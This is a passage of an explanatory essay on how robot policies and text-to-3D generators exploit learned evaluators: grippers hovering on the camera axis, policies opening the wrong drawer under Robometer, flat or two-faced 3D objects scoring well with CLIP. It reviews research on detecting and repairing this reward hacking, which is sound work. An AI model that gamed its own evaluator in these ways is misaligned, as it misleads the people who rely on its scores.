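The students concluded that vision-language models have fundamental weaknesses in spatial reasoning that policies exploit. Their experiment can't establish this, because it doesn't separate what Gemma failed to see from what the prompt told it to ignore. If the same prompt produced the correlation of −0.2 along the viewing axis, that result is unsurprising, because the correct answer there was always close to zero pixels. Other tests suggest that such models judge depth badly, but showing it with this experiment would require a prompt that asked for distance in three dimensions.

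The experiment is better evidence about optimization. Whatever made the score insensitive to depth, training against the score brought the gripper to the viewing axis but left it at the wrong depth. This is the expected result of a smooth score based on distance in the image.

### Was the policy indifferent to depth, or did it prefer to miss?

The policy could have missed because the score didn't depend on depth or because the score was higher for misses. The students write that the policy learned to avoid positions that would require approaching the target in 3D space, which suggests the second explanation, but the success rate doesn't show that misses scored higher.

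Consider, as a rough calculation, a policy that always stops somewhere in a corridor 0.05 units in radius and 0.3 units long, centered on the target, with every position equally likely. The region that counts as success is a ball of the same radius, so the share of successes is

(4/3)πr³ / (πr²L) = 4r / 3L = 4 × 0.05 / (3 × 0.3) ≈ 22%

A policy that was merely blind to depth would therefore miss about 78% of the time without any tendency to avoid the target.

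The reported 7% is lower than the estimated 22%, but that estimate depends heavily on the shape of the corridor. The students give a standard deviation of 0.08 units but don't make clear in which direction. If it describes the sideways spread, and depth is still random over 0.3 units, blind aiming would succeed only about 4% of the time. If it describes the spread in depth, and the positions are centered on the target with no sideways error, blind aiming would succeed 47% of the time. In that case, a 7% success rate would mean that the gripper usually stopped well in front of the target or well behind it, which indifference alone wouldn't predict.

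The 7% success rate confirms that alignment in the image didn't mean the gripper had reached the target, but it doesn't explain why. It may even be an improvement, since a gripper that never moved would succeed about 2% of the time. If so, real and apparent successes increased together, as they do when an evaluator gives both the same score.

The direction of the misses would be more informative. If the score doesn't depend on depth, the gripper should stop behind the target about as often as in front of it. But the prompt's rule about a hidden sphere could favor stopping in front, where the gripper covers the target completely and Gemma may rate the distance as close to zero. A gripper at the correct depth might leave part of the sphere visible and score slightly lower. Finding most of the misses in front of the target would therefore be evidence of active selection.

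### Do policies exploit occlusion?

Other documented cases are hard to find. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems behaving in ways that surprised their developers, 16 of them newly recorded from the researchers involved. Its example of a policy that exploits a single camera angle is again the 2017 gripper. Some cases may go unnoticed, since a hovering gripper looks like a success in the video that researchers would normally check.

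The closest further evidence comes from *SOLE-R1*, which trained robots on 40 tasks using only scores from vision-language models. The robots started with random behavior and had no demonstrations. They reached a success rate of at least 50% on seven tasks with GPT-5 as the evaluator, five with Gemini, and 24 with the paper's own model, SOLE-R1. On many of the failed tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini gave high scores to policies that almost never succeeded. Newer models have since replaced both, so these results are a poor guide to current evaluators.

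The team reviewed 100 attempts by hand and sorted the failures by their main cause. Judgments of success that the images contradicted accounted for 42% of failures with GPT-5, 38% with Gemini 3 Pro and 9% with SOLE-R1. One such error was mistaking occlusion for lifting, when an object that had disappeared from view seemed to have left the table. Another was mistaking a gripper near an object for a grasp.

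The team also trained a version of SOLE-R1 without real videos of failed or clumsy attempts. Policies fooled this version more easily and learned to hover near the target, align poses and hide failures from view. This is the study's closest parallel to the 2017 gripper. But the team gives no count of these behaviors, and its table of causes has no category for camera alignment. "Aligning poses" could also mean lining the gripper up with a handle in space, which has nothing to do with the camera. Rendering the final moments of the simulated attempts from a second angle would have shown how many of the apparent successes depended on the view.

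Occlusion also isn't always accidental in the sense of requiring a precise alignment. In the earlier example, an 8-centimeter gripper stops 20 centimeters short of a cup one meter from the camera. The camera would have to move about 20 centimeters sideways before the center of the cup came into view. A policy that only needs to hide something can succeed from a much wider range of positions than one that needs two edges to meet in the image, so hiding should be easier to learn.

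Occlusion does cause evaluators to make mistakes. The reward model in *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) judged whether tasks were complete with 83.9% accuracy from a single view and 92.8% from several, which cut its errors by more than half. Its developers attribute the improvement to the extra cameras showing what one camera couldn't see. But the test measured how well the model judged attempts, not whether a policy had learned to cause the errors.

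### What if the policy can move the camera?

A policy that controls the camera could directly look for a view that makes it appear successful. *SOLE-R1* states that policies learn to place "the camera or objects" where a vision-language model will report success. The paper's main experiments don't test the camera claim, because GPT-5 and Gemini received images only from an external camera, so moving the wrist camera couldn't have changed the scores they gave.

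The team left out the wrist camera because it made results worse. On ten simple simulated tasks, policies succeeded more often when GPT-5 and Gemini received only the external view than when they received the wrist view or both. Exploitation could be one reason. Simpler possible reasons are that the gripper fills or blocks much of the wrist camera's image, and that the models sometimes interpreted a picture combining both views as showing several robots.

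*Next-Best-View Estimation based on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Active Object Classification* (2021) describes a policy that chose its own views, moving a camera around objects to help a classifier. Over 1,000 random starting positions for each object, the classifier's confidence averaged 53%. It rose to 64% at the first view the policy chose and to 72% at the best of ten. The system was meant to raise confidence, and finding a better view of a real object is a legitimate way to do that. But confidence can also rise because a view happens to suit the classifier, and these averages don't show how often that happened.

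A detector's confidence can also be a poor basis for deciding whether to move the camera. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) tested Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects from a written description, on scenes where clutter hid the target. The correlation between its confidence and how much of the target was visible ranged from −0.22 to 0.21. In the most cluttered scenes, moving the camera improved true visibility by 88 percentage points but the result measured through the detector's confidence by only 8. The detector's confidence was already above its threshold in 92% of those scenes.

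A policy rewarded for that confidence would gain little by looking behind the clutter or by hiding the target, since hiding the target hardly changes the score. The experiment therefore suggests that such a policy would neither seek nor avoid misleading views, and it doesn't show a policy learning to exploit the detector.

Navigation robots can also end up at misleading views without learning to seek them, because a rule that stops the robot when it detects its target also stops it at false detections. In the task studied in *Stubborn* (2022), an agent explores a building until it finds an object such as a bed, and it has to decide at every step whether it has arrived. *Stubborn* reports that relying on single frames led to many false detections. If a detector gives a false detection in 1% of frames, and the errors are independent, an agent that stops at the first detection has a 63% chance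 of stopping wrongly within 100 frames.

The developers responded by accumulating the detector's confidence at each location over many frames. Once the agent came within a meter of a suspected target, a second classifier checked the evidence. If the check failed, the agent marked the location as a false positive so that it wouldn't mistake the same place for a target again.

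## What else do policies exploit in learned success detectors?

Most of the documented exploits of learned success detectors don't depend on where the camera is. Robotics researchers were already describing such exploits by 2019, when a typical success detector was a small network that learned a single task from example images. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, explain how this kind of detector, called a goal classifier, goes wrong. A user collects images of the finished and unfinished task, and the network learns to tell them apart. The robot's reward for an image s is then

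r(s) = log p(success | s)

so a predicted probability of 90% earns about −0.1, and one of 1% earns −4.6. As the robot explores, it produces images unlike any that the user supplied. The network's output for those images is unreliable, and training reinforces whichever ones happen to score well. According to Singh's team, the user could prevent this in advance only by supplying negative examples that cover every state the robot might reach.

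### Using the policy's own images as negatives

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) proposed VICE, a method that needs only examples of the desired outcome. Every image the policy produces enters the classifier's training set as a negative example, and the classifier keeps learning alongside the policy. If the policy finds a strange image that scores well, that image soon becomes a common negative example and its score falls.

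The policy's real successes also enter the training set as failures, but they can still score higher than exploits. For the simplest classifier of this kind, trained on equal numbers of positive and negative images, the ideal score for a type of image is g/(g + q), where g is the share of the user's examples that are of this type and q is the share of the policy's images. If all the user's examples show the finished task, an image of the finished task scores 1 while the policy never finishes. The score drops to 1/1.5, or 0.67, once half of the policy's images show the finished task, and it never falls below 0.5. An exploit that doesn't resemble any of the user's examples always scores 0.

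VICE uses a more elaborate classifier, exp f / (exp f + π), where f is the learned reward and π is the probability the policy assigns to its action. With this form, f should converge to the logarithm of the success probability.

Neither version can correct a perfect camera coincidence, because adding negatives lowers the scores of two identical images together.

The original method also needed a lot of data, which Singh and colleagues put at typically around 50,000 goal images and millions of samples of the robot's behavior. They reduced the number of samples by letting the algorithm reuse old experience, and the number of goal images by asking a person for help during training. At fixed intervals, the robot shows the person the unlabeled image with the highest predicted probability of success, and the person labels it as a success or failure. Asking about the image that the classifier is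 least certain of, which is the more common choice, worked less well. Only images with high scores can be false positives, which are the errors that a policy exploits.

The team tested the methods on a real robot arm with three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box and putting a book on a shelf. Each task took 80 images of successful outcomes, between 25 and 75 questions, and 1.5 to 4 hours of practice. The combined method succeeded in all ten trials of every task. VICE without questions succeeded in 0% of the mug trials, 100% of the cloth trials and 60% of the book trials, while questions without VICE succeeded in 60%, 100% and 0%. A classifier that stayed fixed during training led to no successes.

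Exploitation probably doesn't account for all of those failures. In the team's simulated door-opening task, training with the fixed classifier failed in nearly every run, but so did training with the simulator's true success signal, which gives a robot no guidance until it first succeeds by chance. A fixed classifier may similarly give too little guidance.

Singh's team doesn't describe what the exploits looked like. The classifier received single 84-by-84-pixel images, so some of the exploits could have been scenes that looked successful only from the camera's position. If so, asking a person to label images might have made the exploits worse, because the method adds any image the person approves to its examples of success.

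### One detector for many tasks

Collecting 80 images and answering dozens of questions for each new task takes time, so more recent work trains one reward model on recordings of many robots and applies it to new tasks without further training. But this loses the protection that VICE offered, because the model no longer learns from the mistakes of the policy it is scoring, so its training data must already include the relevant kinds of failure.

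Public robot recordings contain few failures because researchers collect them mainly to teach robots by example. To train RoboReward, Lee and colleagues turned successes into failures. They changed the instruction paired with a video, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos short, before the robot finished. A vision-language model filtered out unsuitable examples, and the team added recordings of real failures that people had scored. The training set had 45,072 examples. Training the smaller of the team's two models without the manufactured failures raised its average error from 0.85 to 1.45 points on a five-point scale.

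RoboReward also worked as a reward on a real robot, where training on its scores raised the success rate from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. When a person gave the rewards, the rates were 75% and 90%. In simulation, Lee's team found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on recorded attempts and the success of the policies trained on it, and concluded that this accuracy is a good guide to how useful a reward model will be. But these experiments measured only how often the policies succeeded, not how they failed.

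Robometer learned from more data, including many more failures. For *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) assembled over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. Progress is hard to label in a failed attempt, so the model also learns from comparisons, picking which of two videos better fulfills an instruction. The pairs contrast a success with a failure, a video that matches the instruction with one of a different task, or a normal video with one that partly runs backward. On unfamiliar scenes, the correlation between the model's ranking of attempts and the true ranking was 0.31 with progress labels alone, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 with failed attempts added as well.

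Liang's team then compared Robometer with the smaller RoboReward model on a real robot that had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. Each model supplied the reward and also ended the attempt when it detected success. RoboReward detected success 51 times during training, but 45 of those detections were false, often because the robot had picked up something other than the bowl. Robometer detected success 18 times, all correctly. The robot's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer. False detections are especially harmful in this setup because they reward the wrong behavior and end the attempt before the robot can correct it.

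In a second task, the robot had to put a toy ear of corn in a pot and then put the lid on. RoboReward often gave full marks when the corn landed near the pot, and the robot learned to drop it in various parts of the dish rack. The success rate stayed at 20% with RoboReward, while training with Robometer raised it to 70%. This error may depend partly on the view, since corn beside a pot can look like it is inside when the rim hides the gap, but the view can't explain the robot picking up the wrong object.

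Robometer's own developers ran these tests, with 20 trials for each result. They also acknowledge that Robometer has no direct information about contact forces or grip firmness, and may miss failures that depend on them until the effects become visible. A gripper that hovers in front of a cup without trying to lift it may show no such effects.

### Too much credit for bad behavior

Other evaluators also give too much credit to bad attempts. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) tested three on real robot recordings that people had scored: ReWiND, a small network that learns from successful videos and altered versions of them; GVL, which prompts a general vision-language model (here GPT-5) to estimate progress; and the Robo-Dopamine reward model.

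Tian and colleagues measured how often each model ranked two attempts at the same task in the same order as the human evaluators, where guessing would give 0.5. The three models scored between 0.72 and 0.77 on picking up and placing objects, in the low to mid 0.6s on reorienting objects and pouring, and between 0.52 and 0.62 on tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. Some of the misrankings may have occurred because they added up the scores for all the frames in an attempt, which can favor longer attempts.

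In one of their examples, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without touching a bowl. The lid knocked into the bowl, but all three models still gave the attempt high scores. In another, a robot spilled nuts while pouring them onto a plate, and the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising as the nuts fell outside it. People could see both mistakes in the video, so the scoring errors didn't require an accidental view.

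Tian's team blames a shortage of recorded failures, which arises because robots break things and waste time when they fail, and because people who assemble datasets often discard the failures that do occur. The team reports that giving GVL even a modest number of real failure videos as examples improved its agreement with people and reduced harmful false positives. Robometer's improvement with failed attempts supports this explanation. But these tests measure how models judge existing recordings, so they don't show which mistakes a policy will learn to cause.

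### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues tested that directly. In their main task, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimeters. The drawer above it was already partly open. If the robot failed the task but pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimeters further out, the team counted a wrong-object failure, in which the robot performs the requested action on an object the instruction didn't name.

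The robot used a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into a sequence of movements. Before reinforcement learning, it opened the right drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong one in 14.1%. The researchers then trained copies of the policy on different rewards and used the simulator's record of the drawers to label the outcomes. The table gives the average changes in percentage points.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
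|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's true measure of completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Every run that trained this starting policy on a learned reward increased both successes and wrong-object failures. With the true reward, the small increase in wrong-object failures was within the margin of error. The effect was smaller for a second starting policy on a different drawer layout, where wrong-object failures rose by 3.8 points under Robometer.

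An engineer who monitored only the success rate would have seen steady improvement. With the second starting policy, training on Robometer turned 302 failures that had not involved the wrong object into successes, but it turned another 189 into wrong-object failures.

Robometer's published recipe has an additional weakness. It penalizes the robot for every step until Robometer's probability of success passes 0.6, so an early detection reduces the total penalty. In a related set of drawer experiments, 89% of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer passed this threshold, compared with only 73% of successes. The failures also passed it earlier, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for successes.

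### Why Robometer looked accurate

A detector's AUROC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850. But when Luo's team compared successes with only the wrong-object failures, its AUROC was 0.539, barely better than guessing.

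The overall figure is an average over the two kinds of failure, weighted by how common they are. Of the initial policy's 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, in which the robot usually made little progress. Robometer separated successes from those other failures with an AUROC of 0.914, so

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

The easy cases make up 83% of the weight, so the overall figure would still have been 0.76 even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success.

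Wrong-object failures multiplied because Robometer scored them well above the average attempt. Their average score was 0.61, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts together. Under the growth rule, an outcome becomes more common at first if it scores above the attempts it can replace. Opening the wrong drawer could replace any other attempt, so its score only had to exceed the overall average.

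Luo's team also rescored the recordings with different instructions. With "pick up the cup," nearly every score fell to about 0.01, so Robometer had used the instruction to identify the kind of task. But when the instruction was to open the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top one averaged 0.60. The scores depended on whether the instruction was to open a drawer, but not on which drawer it named. Training Robometer on mismatched instructions evidently didn't fix this, perhaps because a model can easily reject a video of an entirely different task without knowing which object the instruction means.

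With stronger selection, success can fall as well. In a simpler version of the experiment, training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns for the diffusion policy. In one run of 64 attempts before and after training, successes fell from 12 to 4 while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. The same policy trained on the true reward reached 54 successes, so the task was learnable even with this restriction.

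### Predicting the failure before training

The growth rule depends only on the initial policy's attempts and their scores, so it can be tested by making predictions before training. Luo and colleagues did this on a second task, in which a robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block with a second cube present as a decoy. The robot had learned from demonstrations, half of which showed the decoy being stacked, and it chose between the cubes largely by position instead of color.

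Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of two positions. With a slightly different red decoy in that position, stacking the decoy scored 0.67 on average and stacking the target scored 0.55. When the cubes swapped places, the target averaged 0.73 and the decoy 0.52. The robot was choosing between positions, so the two kinds of stack competed directly, and the rule predicted that wrong-object failures would increase only when the decoy was in the second position.

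In the first arrangement, training on Robometer raised wrong-object failures from 20% to 69% of attempts, while training on the true reward eliminated them. In the second, training on Robometer also eliminated them and raised success to 88%. A third arrangement put the target in the first position but alternated the red decoy with a blue one, which Robometer scored much lower. The team predicted that wrong-object failures would not increase, and they again fell to zero.

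For the third prediction, the team also had to assume that the robot would learn one preference for position and use it with both decoys, which proved correct. Applied to each decoy separately, the rule would have predicted a shift toward the red one. Using the rule therefore requires knowing which behaviors the policy can trade for one another. The paper doesn't explain why Robometer gave the second position higher scores. The camera angle may have contributed, and scoring the same stacks from another camera would help settle whether it did.

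The team tested whether the drawer result would carry over to hardware by running the policies, without further training, on a real Franka robot arm with a full-size copy of the simulated cabinet. Over 120 trials per condition, the wrong-object failure rate was 8.3% with the initial policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the true reward. Success rates, in the same order, were 10.8%, 17.5% and 20.0%. The wrong-object failure rate was 14.2 points higher after training on Robometer than after training on the true reward, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 points, so the size of the difference is uncertain although its direction is clear.

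Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check that an engineer can run before training. The engineer collects attempts from the initial policy, labels the wrong-object failures and scores every attempt with the proposed reward. If the wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they compete with, training on that reward is likely to make them more common. The check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It was correct in all nine of the team's studies, including seven where the prediction was made before training.

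The check works only for a failure that somebody has thought of and can recognize. For real robots, the team suggests having a person watch the videos and label the attempts. This works for drawers, but not for a camera coincidence that also fools the person. Rare failures may also be missing from the sample. An alignment with a 1 in 100 chance would appear about five times in 512 attempts, while one with a 1 in 27,000 chance would be missing from 98% of such samples.

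### Putting the other objects back

Several simple remedies didn't work. Training less only slowed the problem, because wrong-object failures under Robometer increased with distance from the initial policy at every checkpoint. Subtracting the score for an instruction that named the wrong drawer ranked wrong-object failures above successes. A separate classifier trained on the simulator's labels raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures, but it needed labels for 384 attempts at this one task, much like the classifiers of 2019.

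The team's main fix needs no labels. After each attempt, the simulator recreates the eight frames that Robometer receives, with every object not named in the instruction returned to its starting position. Robometer then scores the edited frames. If the robot opened the upper drawer, that drawer appears as it was at the start, and the robot gets no credit for moving it.

On the initial policy's attempts, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average score of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the edited frames then raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same changes as training with the true reward. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had done the most harm, wrong-object failures disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer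 in 10.8% of trials.

Two further experiments tested why the repair worked. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back still produced many wrong-object failures, so the reset was necessary. Giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than a millimeter reduced successes on the drawers from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts. That rule was too strict for the drawers because 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer.

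The repair requires a simulator that can restore and edit the scene, although the resulting policy can run on a real robot. It also wouldn't expose a gripper that hovers in front of an object without touching it. The procedure doesn't move the camera, the robot or the object named in the instruction, so if the instruction is to touch the cup, the edited frames still show the gripper overlapping the cup.

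### Which errors grow first?

An open upper drawer is visible from almost anywhere in front of the cabinet. It still looks like the upper drawer if the camera moves a little to the side, so an accidental viewpoint didn't cause the failure. The images contained the information Robometer needed, but the model failed to connect it with the instruction, so a second camera would only have shown the same mistake from another angle.

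In the drawer experiments, false positives from wrong-object failures far outnumbered any that might have come from the camera's position. The restricted version with 24 noise patterns produced 1,130 wrong-object failures and 1,325 other failures. The reported rates imply that Robometer's success threshold accepted about 1,010 of the wrong-object failures and 21 of the others. Even if all 21 were camera coincidences, they would be only about 2% of the false positives.

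That is evidence about drawers more than about robot tasks in general. Like lifting, opening a drawer requires visible movement, which a robot can't fake just by lining things up in the camera's view. The experiment also made another mistake easy, because the upper drawer was already partly open. A fair comparison would need a task where both kinds of error are possible, such as touching or reaching.

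The growth rule applies to both kinds because it doesn't depend on why the evaluator is wrong. But the starting frequencies can make a large difference. Training on Robometer raised wrong-object failures from about 14% to 25% of attempts, a factor of 1.8. A camera coincidence that started at 1% and grew by the same factor would reach only 1.8%, going from about five attempts to nine in a test of 512. Luo's team would have had trouble distinguishing that increase from chance, and would have filed those attempts under "other failures" anyway.

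Errors about which object the robot should handle, or whether it did the job properly, may therefore dominate early training on many tasks because untrained robots already make them often. Camera coincidences could matter more when the robot reaches toward a single target, as in the Stanford experiment, where there is no wrong object to choose and many failed attempts already lie close to the viewing axis. They could also matter more after a repair, because once choosing the wrong drawer no longer earns a high score, the policy has one less error to exploit instead.

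## Do 3D generators and animals exploit a fixed viewpoint too?

Few robot experiments could have revealed a camera coincidence, but other optimizers also depend on how things look from a limited set of viewpoints. The closest comparison is text-to-3D generation, in which a program builds a 3D object to match a caption. When only an image model evaluates the object, a wrong shape can score well because pictures of it look right.

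### Flat shapes that look solid

Jain, Mildenhall and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields*, used CLIP as the evaluator. Their method, Dream Fields, represents the object as a neural radiance field, the same kind of network that ViewFool used. At every step, it picks a camera position p, renders an image I(θ, p) from the network's settings θ, and compares that image with the caption y. The loss is

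L(θ, p, y) = −g(I(θ, p)) · h(y)

where g and h are the lists of numbers that CLIP computes for the image and the caption. The renderer is differentiable, so the algorithm can calculate how each setting affects the score and adjust them all at once.

Jain's team normally sampled the camera's horizontal angle from a full circle. When they sampled it from a narrow range, the objects tended to come out flat, like billboards. In a test with a bird, the front view looked realistic whatever the range, but the narrow ranges distorted the side and rear views. The team showed this in pictures and didn't measure it.

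A rough calculation shows why a narrow range allows this. Suppose a bird spans 168 pixels, the width of the team's smaller images, and its beak should stick out by a tenth of that. Turning the camera by 10 degrees shifts the tip of the beak by about 3 pixels relative to the head (168 × 0.1 × sin 10°). A beak painted on a flat surface would look nearly the same, so the score hardly depends on depth. As with a gripper on the viewing axis, the evaluator scores the two versions about equally, so a flat bird can result without outscoring a solid one.

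Placing cameras all around the object lowers a flat shape's score, because a flat bird seen edge-on shrinks to a line. Averaging the score over many views favors shapes that keep looking right as the view changes, much as Freeman's generic view term does. But a card painted on both sides still looks at least half its full width from two thirds of horizontal directions, so random cameras don't rule it out.

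Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *DreamFusion*, added other defenses. They replaced CLIP with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise from pictures. DreamFusion renders an image x from a random camera, adds noise ε, and has the model estimate the noise given the caption. The estimate, ε̂, differs from ε in ways that indicate how the picture should change to fit the caption better. The algorithm passes that difference back through the renderer, using the gradient

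average of w · (ε̂ − ε) · ∂x/∂θ

where w is a weight that depends on the amount of noise. DreamFusion also varies the position of the light and sometimes renders the whole object in white. A squirrel painted on a flat surface disappears in white, while a solid squirrel still has visible shading.

Poole's team measured how often a version of CLIP matched a rendered object to its own caption out of 153 captions. An improved version of Dream Fields scored 78.6% when its objects were rendered in color but only 1.3%, close to chance, when they were rendered in white. DreamFusion scored 75.1% in color and 42.5% in white. The color scores alone would have made Dream Fields look slightly better. The white test favors DreamFusion somewhat, because its training included white images.

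The DreamFusion team also added the defenses one at a time. The simplest version scored highest on images showing only surface color, even though it produced a bulldog with several heads. Mentioning the viewpoint in captions, varying the lighting and using white renders all improved the geometry. Even with all of these defenses, DreamFusion sometimes painted an entire scene onto one flat surface.

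Changing the camera also doesn't remove errors that the evaluator makes from every angle. Jain's team tested Dream Fields objects from a held-out camera position. The version of CLIP that had guided the optimization matched 93.5% of the objects to their captions, compared with 79.1% of real photographs. A separately trained network matched 35.6% of the objects and 75.2% of the photographs.

### Why do some animals get two faces?

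The bulldog's extra heads are an example of the Janus problem, named after the Roman god with two faces. The generator puts a face on the back of an animal's head as well as the front, so the animal seems to face the camera whether it is viewed from the front or from behind.

Using random cameras doesn't prevent a 3D generator from giving an animal two faces if the evaluator scores each image separately. Suppose an image scores 0.8 if it shows a face and 0.7 if it shows the back of a head. A correct animal averages 0.75 over the front and back views, while one with two faces averages 0.8. The score doesn't penalize the second face because it never compares the two images.

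An evaluator that knew the camera's position could in principle reject a face that appears in a view from behind. DreamFusion therefore adds phrases such as "back view" to the caption, but image models don't reliably follow them. *Re-imagine the Negative Prompt Algorithm* (2023) gives the example of a model that draws the front of a peacock when the prompt asks for its back. In *RecDreamer* (2025), Zheng, Lin and colleagues also found that diffusion models favor front views even when the prompt specifies another direction.

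Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Energy Guidance for View-Consistent Text-to-3D Generation*, traced this preference to the training photographs. They sorted 10,000 images sampled from a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, an image model, and found that front views were overrepresented. They also examined the corrected images the model proposed as a 3D object took shape. Front views can dominate these images even when the cameras are spread evenly, so the optimizer keeps making the back of the object look more like a front.

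The evaluator can score a 3D model with the Janus problem higher than a correct one, so optimization can actively select for the fault. *DreamControl* (2023) avoided computing CLIP scores over several views because extra faces could raise them.

A second face isn't an accidental viewpoint, however, because it still looks like a face after the camera moves a few degrees. A viewer has to go around the object to notice the problem. The generator can also reshape the back of a head without changing the front. A gripper has only one position, and that position has to look right from every camera, so varying the camera should work better against hovering than against extra faces.

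### How far has the problem been solved?

One remedy is to judge several views together. In *MVDream*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model to generate multiple views of the same object at once, with connections that let the content of each view affect the others. They suspected that even perfect knowledge of the camera's position would not be enough, because an eagle might look straight ahead in the front view and to its right in the back view, even with its body correctly placed in both.

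*GradeADreamer* (2024) used MVDream to guide the first stage of generation and reported multiple faces for one of only 15 prompts (6.67%), compared with 36% to 40% for three older generators. In *DreamCS*, Zou, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested MVDream itself with 60 prompts and 60 human judges, and found that 52% of its objects had Janus faults.

Zou's team compared two kinds of additional reward. One was based on human preferences learned from rendered images, and the other came from the team's own reward model, which evaluated the 3D surface directly. Zhang's team steered the image model's internal features toward those of back-view images. The table shows the share of objects with Janus faults before and after each remedy.

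| Study | Generator | Remedy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | DreamFusion | Image-based preferences (DreamDPO) | 61% | 50% |
| Zou and colleagues | DreamFusion | 3D reward | 61% | 41% |
| Zou and colleagues | MVDream | Image-based preferences (DreamDPO) | 52% | 43% |
| Zou and colleagues | MVDream | 3D reward | 52% | 30% |
| Zhang and colleagues | DreamFusion | Steering toward back views | 73% | 64% |
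| Zhang and colleagues | Magic3D | Steering toward back views | 68% | 56% |
| Zhang and colleagues | LucidDreamer | Steering toward back views | 58% | 48% |

The 3D reward helped more than the image-based one with both generators, which suggests that access to the shape itself is valuable. But when Zou's team gave the 3D reward too much weight, the shapes became distorted.

The rates aren't comparable between studies, because the prompts and judges differed. Zhang's team inspected the objects by hand. It reports using 124 prompts, but the percentages for DreamFusion and Magic3D fit 110 objects. The experiments also used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image model from 2022, so they don't show how often current commercial systems fail.

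Many developers have since switched methods instead of repairing the old one. *VAR-3D* (2026) describes a move toward systems that generate consistent views and then reconstruct an object from them, and more recently toward models that learn directly from 3D data. Even so, *Muses* (2026) reports that generators that produce an object in one pass still handle truly novel concepts poorly, and *MOC-3D* (2026) reports that Janus faults persist for abstract prompts and those outside the training data.

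### A court arranged for one viewer

Male great bowerbirds in Australia arrange objects for a viewer who stands in a particular place. A male builds an avenue of sticks that opens onto courts covered with stones, bones and shells, and the female watches his display from inside the avenue. *Acoustic effects complement visual displays of Great Bowerbird bowers* reports that the avenue is 60 to 100 centimeters long. Males put smaller objects near the avenue and larger ones farther away, which creates forced perspective (Kelley and Endler, 2017, *How do great bowerbirds construct perspective illusions?*).

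An object of width w at distance d spans an angle of about w/d radians. A 2-centimeter stone 50 centimeters from the female and a 4-centimeter stone 100 centimeters away both span 0.04 radians, or 2.3 degrees, so they look equally wide to her. If every object's width is proportional to its distance from her, the court looks like an even mosaic. A bird facing the avenue from 50 centimeters beyond the larger stone would see that stone as four times as wide as the smaller one.

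The effect depends on the viewer's position but doesn't require exact alignment. If the female moved 5 centimeters closer, the two stones would differ in apparent width by only about 6%. Her view is therefore not accidental in the way that a head-on view of a wire cube is.

Males maintain the arrangement. Endler, Endler and Doerr described it in 2010, and Kelley and Endler's 2017 paper summarizes that work and a 2012 follow-up. When experimenters rearranged the objects to improve or worsen the size gradient, the males restored their original gradients within three days. For the 2017 study, Kelley and Endler moved every object off one court at each of 14 bowers. The males placed the first object after 45 minutes on average. In the ten cases with clear enough video, the first ten objects already formed a gradient about as good as the old one.

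It is less certain whether the illusion wins mates. Kelley and Endler reported in *Illusions promote mating success in great bowerbirds* (2012) that mating success was related to the female's view of the gradient, which explained much more of the variation in success than the gradient's strength did. But a male that builds a better court may also be more attractive in other ways. *Comment on "Illusions promote mating success in great bowerbirds"* (2012) argued that the statistical support was inadequate, that the analysis wrongly excluded important data, and that other display traits explained mating success. Endler, Mielke and Kelley published a response the same year.

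Researchers also disagree about whether differences between courts reflect the males' skill. In 2015, Doerr and Endler attributed the differences to the available objects, because males that received another bower's objects built gradients like the donor's. Kelley and Endler reply that some of those males had received snail shells of nearly uniform size, which limited what they could build. In an unpublished follow-up that swapped more similar sets of objects, each male's new gradient correlated strongly with his previous one.

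These experiments measured the courts and the birds' behavior, not what females perceive. Firkins and Kelley (2022) tested perception more directly in another species. In *Does shading on great argus Argusianus argus feathers create a three-dimensional illusion?*, they trained chickens to tell convex shapes from concave ones by their shading. The chickens then treated pictures of the shaded spots on great argus feathers as convex. So birds can respond to a flat pattern as if it had depth, though this doesn't show what female bowerbirds see in a court.

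### Does the male optimize the view?

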